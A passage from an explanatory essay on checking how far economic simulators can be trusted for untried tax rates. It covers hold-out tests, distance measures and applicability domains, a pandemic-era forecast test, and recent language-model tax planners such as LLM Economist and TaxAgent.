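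A random hold-out would make the simulator look more accurate. If the analyst withholds a tenth of the region-years at random, all four tax rates remain in the data and the error is only about 0.13 hours. That is the error for policies that governments have already tried. In real regional data, a random hold-out makes the simulator look even better, because the years just before and after a withheld year usually stay in the data and closely resemble it.

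Here the distance from the centre ranks the errors correctly, while the distance to the nearest observed rate does not distinguish between them. This is because the simulator fits a straight line to a gentle curve, which produces the largest errors at the ends. If people instead behaved unusually in a narrow band of tax rates between two regimes, the distance to the nearest observed rate would be the better predictor of error. So a measure that works for one simulator may fail for another.

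The number of regimes limits what the test can establish. If four regimes have different distances and the errors are unrelated to them, the errors will still fall in the same order as the distances one time in 24. With three regimes, this happens one time in six. More region-years under the same policies would make the estimate of each error more precise but would not add a regime.

Reforms also tend to coincide with other events, such as recessions and changes of government. For comparison, the analyst can withhold equally long periods that had no reform. If the errors in those periods are just as large, the new policy is probably not the main cause of the errors in the reform periods.

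### From errors to a cut-off

Once the analyst has plotted error against distance, the ministry can choose a cut-off by deciding how much error it can accept. In the example, a straight line through the errors at the two distances reaches 0.3 hours at about 1.5 standard deviations from the centre. In the full data, that corresponds to tax rates between 21.6 and 38.4 per cent. This cut-off is based on the error in hours, which a conventional 5 per cent threshold for a Mahalanobis distance does not take into account.

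The plot cannot support a cut-off beyond the largest distance tested, because the analyst would then be extrapolating errors instead of hours. A 50 per cent tax rate is 3.6 standard deviations from the centre of the full data. Extending the plot's line predicts an error of about 0.56 hours there, but the true error is 1.84 hours, because the curve keeps bending away from the simulator's straight line.

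Environmental scientists face a similar problem when they use a model trained on a few measurement sites to map a whole continent. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) introduced the area of applicability, the part of the map where the error estimated by cross-validation should still hold. Cross-validation divides the data into groups, called folds, and predicts each from the others. Their dissimilarity index is the distance from a new location to the nearest training observation, divided by the average distance between training observations. Distance is measured across the model's input variables, with more weight on those that matter more to its predictions. A location is inside the area if its index is no larger than the highest index among the training observations, after removing outliers, when each is compared only with observations in other folds. In their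 simulations, errors inside the area were comparable to the cross-validation error.

The choice of folds has a large effect on the area of applicability. If each tax regime is a fold, the nearest observation in another fold is always 5 points away and the average distance between observations is about 6.25 points, so the cut-off is 0.8. The area then extends to a tax rate of 42.5 per cent. With random folds, almost every observation has the same tax rate as an observation in another fold, so the cut-off is zero and the area includes only the four existing rates.

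Even the better choice is too permissive here. At 42.5 per cent, the straight-line simulator is off by 0.63 hours, 1.5 times its largest error in the regime hold-outs. The dissimilarity index gives 5 points beyond the data the same weight as 5 points between two regimes, although predicting between regimes is easier.

Chemists use the term applicability domain for the molecules on which they trust a model that predicts activity from structure. One common rule excludes any molecule whose leverage is more than three times the average in the training data. In the tax example, this rule happens to give the same upper limit of 42.5 per cent, with the same error. The rule is a convention and does not depend on how accurate the predictions are.

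Sheridan and colleagues found in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator for Prediction Accuracy in QSAR* (2004) that predictions were more accurate for molecules with close neighbours in the training data. But there are many exceptions, called activity cliffs, where two nearly identical molecules differ greatly in activity. Tax policy has similar cliffs, such as a benefit that families lose entirely at one income threshold.

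Engineers more often ask how much of a simulator's intended use their experiments cover. Hemez, Atamturktur and Unal (2010), in *Defining predictive maturity for validated numerical simulations*, combine this coverage with the remaining prediction error and the number of parameters adjusted to fit the data. They tracked the resulting index for a model of beryllium's strength as more experiments became available. If a ministry were considering tax rates from 20 to 50 per cent, regimes with rates from 22.5 to 37.5 per cent would cover half of that range. Coverage is useful for planning experiments, but it does not give the expected error for a particular proposal.

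### A hold-out that included the pandemic

Mi and colleagues calibrated their simulator of the American economy by starting it in 2014 and choosing its economic parameters to fit 2015 to 2019. They then used it to predict 2020 to 2025, which they had withheld from calibration. Their loss combines errors in the levels and growth rates of several national totals.

| Years and simulated shocks | Loss before calibration | Loss after calibration | Improvement |
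|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, shocks used in calibration | 1.87 | 1.03 | 45% |
| 2015–2019, new shocks | 1.96 | 1.31 | 33% |
| 2020–2025, new shocks | 4.45 | 3.70 | 17% |

New shocks in the same years raised the loss by 28 per cent, but moving to later years nearly tripled it. An analyst who checked only the second row would have badly underestimated the error for the later period.

This still does not test the effect of distance. The later predictions are six to eleven years ahead instead of one to five, and the period includes a pandemic and new fiscal policies. A single withheld block cannot separate these causes. Mi and colleagues also do not report how far the later years lay from the calibration data.

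Their yearly forecasts could provide a better test. They restarted the simulator from the observed state in each year from 2014 to 2024, and from 2020 onwards they also recalibrated it on the preceding five years. An analyst could measure how far each predicted state lay from the data available at the time and compare forecasts with the same horizon. That would give several pairs of distance and error instead of one.

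For individual households, however, the simulator's typical errors were no larger in the pandemic years than in the years used for training. Mi and colleagues trained this part of the simulator on survey data from 2014 to 2018. The typical error in predicted consumption was 0.546 standard deviations both in those years and in 2020 to 2024. For hours worked, it was 0.522 in the first period and 0.521 in the second.

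Part of that stability arises because each prediction starts from the household's own earlier consumption or hours. The simulator predicts only the change, and it does this poorly. In the later years, the typical error in the predicted change was 0.883 standard deviations for consumption and 0.941 for hours. Predicting the same average change for every household would give an error of 1, so the simulator explains about 22 per cent of the variation in consumption changes and 11 per cent in hours changes. If a model explains little of the variation anywhere, its accuracy can't fall much as distance increases. A flat plot of error against distance is therefore reassuring only when the errors are also small, and for a tax reform the errors that matter are those in the predicted change.

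### Distant but accurate, near but wrong

A prediction far from the data can be accurate if the mechanism behind it stays the same. Some mechanisms in tax policy are certain to stay the same because the law defines them. A person who earns 1,000 a week and faces a flat tax of 50 per cent owes 500, even if no government has ever set that rate. It is uncertain whether the person will still earn 1,000 at that rate.

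Suppose someone works 36 hours a week for that income at a 30 per cent tax rate and pays 300 in tax. At a 50 per cent rate, the straight-line model predicts 32 hours and revenue of 444. If the curved model is true, the person works 30 hours and pays 417. The error in total revenue is less than 7 per cent, but the predicted increase of 144 is about 24 per cent too large. Whether the proposal is too far from the data depends on which figure the ministry needs, so each outcome requires its own plot and cut-off.

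Some earlier examples combined a large distance with a much smaller error. This happened with the randomly assigned cases in Sambanis and Michaelides' simulations, and with the immodest monetary policy that hardly changed beliefs in one version of Leeper and Zha's model. Besides the distance, the analyst needed to know how cases received the treatment in the first example and which regimes people considered possible in the second.

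A large error at a small distance is more dangerous than the reverse, because the measure gives no warning of it. One cause is a variable missing from the state, such as the pandemic in the American simulator's forecast for 2020.

Mi and colleagues then supplied the missing event by hand. They reduced hours in 2020 to 96, 92 or 88 per cent of what households had planned, while keeping the simulator's parameters fixed. In the middle scenario, hours fell by 7.8 per cent, output by 3.3 per cent and consumption by 4.4 per cent, and the directions matched the data. When they removed the restriction in 2021, the simulated economy recovered without further help:

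| Growth in 2021 | Simulated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| Output | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Consumption | 3.1% | 8.5% |

The results for hours and output suggest that parts of the simulator still worked in an unusual year. This evidence is modest, because Mi and colleagues chose the size of the shock after the event rather than estimating it from data. The large error for consumption also shows that errors at the same distance can differ greatly between outcomes.

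A new kind of response can cause the same kind of error. After the 1986 tax reform, many American businesses changed their legal form so that their profits appeared on their owners' personal tax returns. This raised reported personal income but had little to do with how much people worked. A simulator that treated reported income as a measure of effort would have wrongly attributed the increase to people working more, even if its calibration data covered the new tax rates.

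A simulator sometimes gets the size of a familiar response wrong. Among households whose income fell, Mi and colleagues' simulator predicted a median drop in consumption about 2.4 times the observed drop. Falling incomes are common in survey data, so a distance check would not flag these households. A hold-out test would reveal the mistake, but only if the analyst reported errors separately for households with falling, stable and rising incomes.

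### Tax policies designed by AI

Since 2025, several research groups have used AI systems to design tax policies in simulated economies. These systems can quickly search many policies, including ones no government has tried, so it matters how their designers check the simulator.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) use language models to play both a tax planner and up to 100 workers with different occupations and opinions. They fit the workers' skills to incomes in the 2023 American Community Survey. The planner can change each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points per simulated tax year. This limit prevents sudden jumps but hardly restricts the final policy, since a standard run lasts about 23 tax years.

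With the seven American tax brackets, the planner flattened the lowest four and cut the top rate by 5 points. Simulated social welfare rose by 93 per cent compared with actual US rates, while a grid search starting from the planner's solution raised it by 114 per cent. Part of these gains may come from an assumed penalty for dissatisfaction. Workers lose a lot of utility when a language model judges them dissatisfied with their taxes. Karten and colleagues set this penalty so that a mismatch of one bracket halves utility, rather than estimating it from people's behaviour.

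The comparison with census data shows that simulated skills reproduce the American income distribution, but it cannot show how people respond to taxes. Everyone in a single year's survey faced the same federal schedule, so there is no other schedule to hold out for testing. Karten and colleagues also sample traits such as age and occupation separately, so the simulation may include combinations that are rare in the real population.

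The planner in *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) has more freedom. It starts from the US federal rates and can set each bracket's rate anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. In one published example, it raised the top rate from 37 to 45 per cent and every other rate except the lowest by 3 to 6 points. A language model decides how much each of 50 households works and spends over 120 months. Of the four tax systems tested, TaxAgent's produced the best long-run combination of equality and productivity, and mostly still did when other language models acted as the planner. This supports the planner's robustness but does not test whether the simulated households respond like real ones.

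*ADAGE*, by Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), is a general framework in which one program sets the rules of an economy while others learn how to behave under them. In its tax experiment, the government uses four parameters between 0 and 1 to set the level and progressivity of an income tax and an asset tax. With no progressivity, the income tax is a flat share of income, so the permitted range runs from no tax to a tax that takes all income. The learned policy raised simulated welfare well above the no-tax level, as households worked less, saved less and consumed more.

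Evans and colleagues let households relearn their behaviour whenever taxes change, which partly answers the Lucas critique. But the households learn to maximise an assumed utility function, so they adapt correctly only if that function describes real people. In a separate experiment on price forecasts in a market, the paper does calibrate a model to human behaviour, which reduced the average error from 0.013 to 0.005. That result does not apply to tax responses, which involve different decisions in a different model.

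In Mi and colleagues' study, a language model proposes taxes or pension rules, tries them in the calibrated simulator and selects one. When the goal was a larger economy, the selected tax policies produced 8.9 per cent more simulated GDP by 2025 and 13.3 per cent more hours worked than policies the language model chose without the simulator. With the pandemic shock included, the gains were 10.3 and 15.3 per cent. When the goal was a larger pension fund, the average contribution rate rose from 9.4 to 17.5 per cent.

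| System | Data used for calibration | How far the policies moved | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Economist | US incomes in 2023 | Top tax rate down 5 points | Simulated welfare under other tax schedules |
| TaxAgent | None stated | Top tax rate up 8 points in a printed example | Simulated outcomes under other tax systems and language models |
| ADAGE | None stated for the tax experiment | Parameters free between 0 and 1; final values not stated | Simulated welfare without taxes |
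| Economic World Model | US household surveys for 2014–2018 and national data for 2015–2019 | Average pension contribution up 8.1 points; hours up 13 to 15% under the tax policies | Forecasts for withheld years |

Wang and colleagues (in their TaxAgent study), Evans and colleagues, and Mi and colleagues do not report how far their proposed policies lie from the calibration data, or any test of their predictions on a withheld policy. Mi and colleagues come closest, because they withheld later years and included simulations of historical policy in their plots. But they score the chosen policies in the same simulator that the language model used to choose them, so any overestimate that led the model to choose a policy also raises that policy's final score.

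In the comparisons with an untaxed economy, the baseline may be farther from the data than the AI's proposal, because no modern American data come from an economy without taxes. An error about the baseline affects the estimated gain as much as an equally large error about the proposal.

Language models also make the distance harder to define. When one simulates a household, its behaviour comes largely from its training text, which no one can list as region-years. A regime hold-out is still possible, but old reforms are unsuitable because the training text may describe their results. Reforms introduced after the training data end would be a fairer test.

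### When new data are worth collecting

If past regimes do not reach far enough, a government can try a new policy on a small scale. Parikh and colleagues studied when this is worthwhile. They consider an operator who runs many units in parallel, such as stores, with a simulator that may have become outdated. The operator can keep the simulator's policy, refit the simulator to data from the policy in use, try other actions on all units, or run a randomised experiment on some of them for a fixed period.

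| What has happened since calibration | What their results imply |
|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | No strategy improves on the simulator's best policy |
| A change has ended, and data from the current policy reveal the new best action | Refitting to those data is enough |
| A change has ended, but those data do not reveal the new best action | Trying other actions can add value |
| The change continues | Trying other actions can add value, because refitting lags behind |

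Losses are particularly large when the effects of an action that nobody takes keep changing. Suppose a wage subsidy that no region pays becomes more useful every year, so that going without it costs 1 million in the first year, 2 million in the second and so on. The total loss is 55 million after ten years and 210 million after twenty. Parikh and colleagues prove that in such cases the loss grows with the square of the time horizon. Neither a distance measure nor a hold-out test on past data would reveal the problem, because the current policy stays in familiar states and its outcomes remain as predicted.

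The government does not know which row of the table applies. If nothing has changed and an untried action is worse, every trial of it causes a loss. An experiment's budget limits this loss, but trying new actions on all units leaves it unlimited and can lead to bankruptcy. Parikh and colleagues therefore prefer experiments when mistakes cause large losses and there may have been no change at all.

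They also compared the strategies in a simulated fleet of vending machines whose customers' demand can shift. When stocking the wrong amount was cheap, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few per cent. When stocking errors were expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines, refitting to current data did best where the shift was hidden. When the shift affected many machines, experiments did best in most scenarios, although one method of continuous exploration did best when demand changed most slowly.

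A regional tax trial would have the limits of regional data noted earlier, but even a small one would let the analyst compare distance with error over a wider range. In the example with four tax regimes, a trial at 42.5 per cent would reveal an error of 0.63 hours, while the line fitted to past errors predicted 0.39. The ministry would then know, before it set a rate of 50 per cent for everyone, that errors grow faster at high tax rates than the line predicted.
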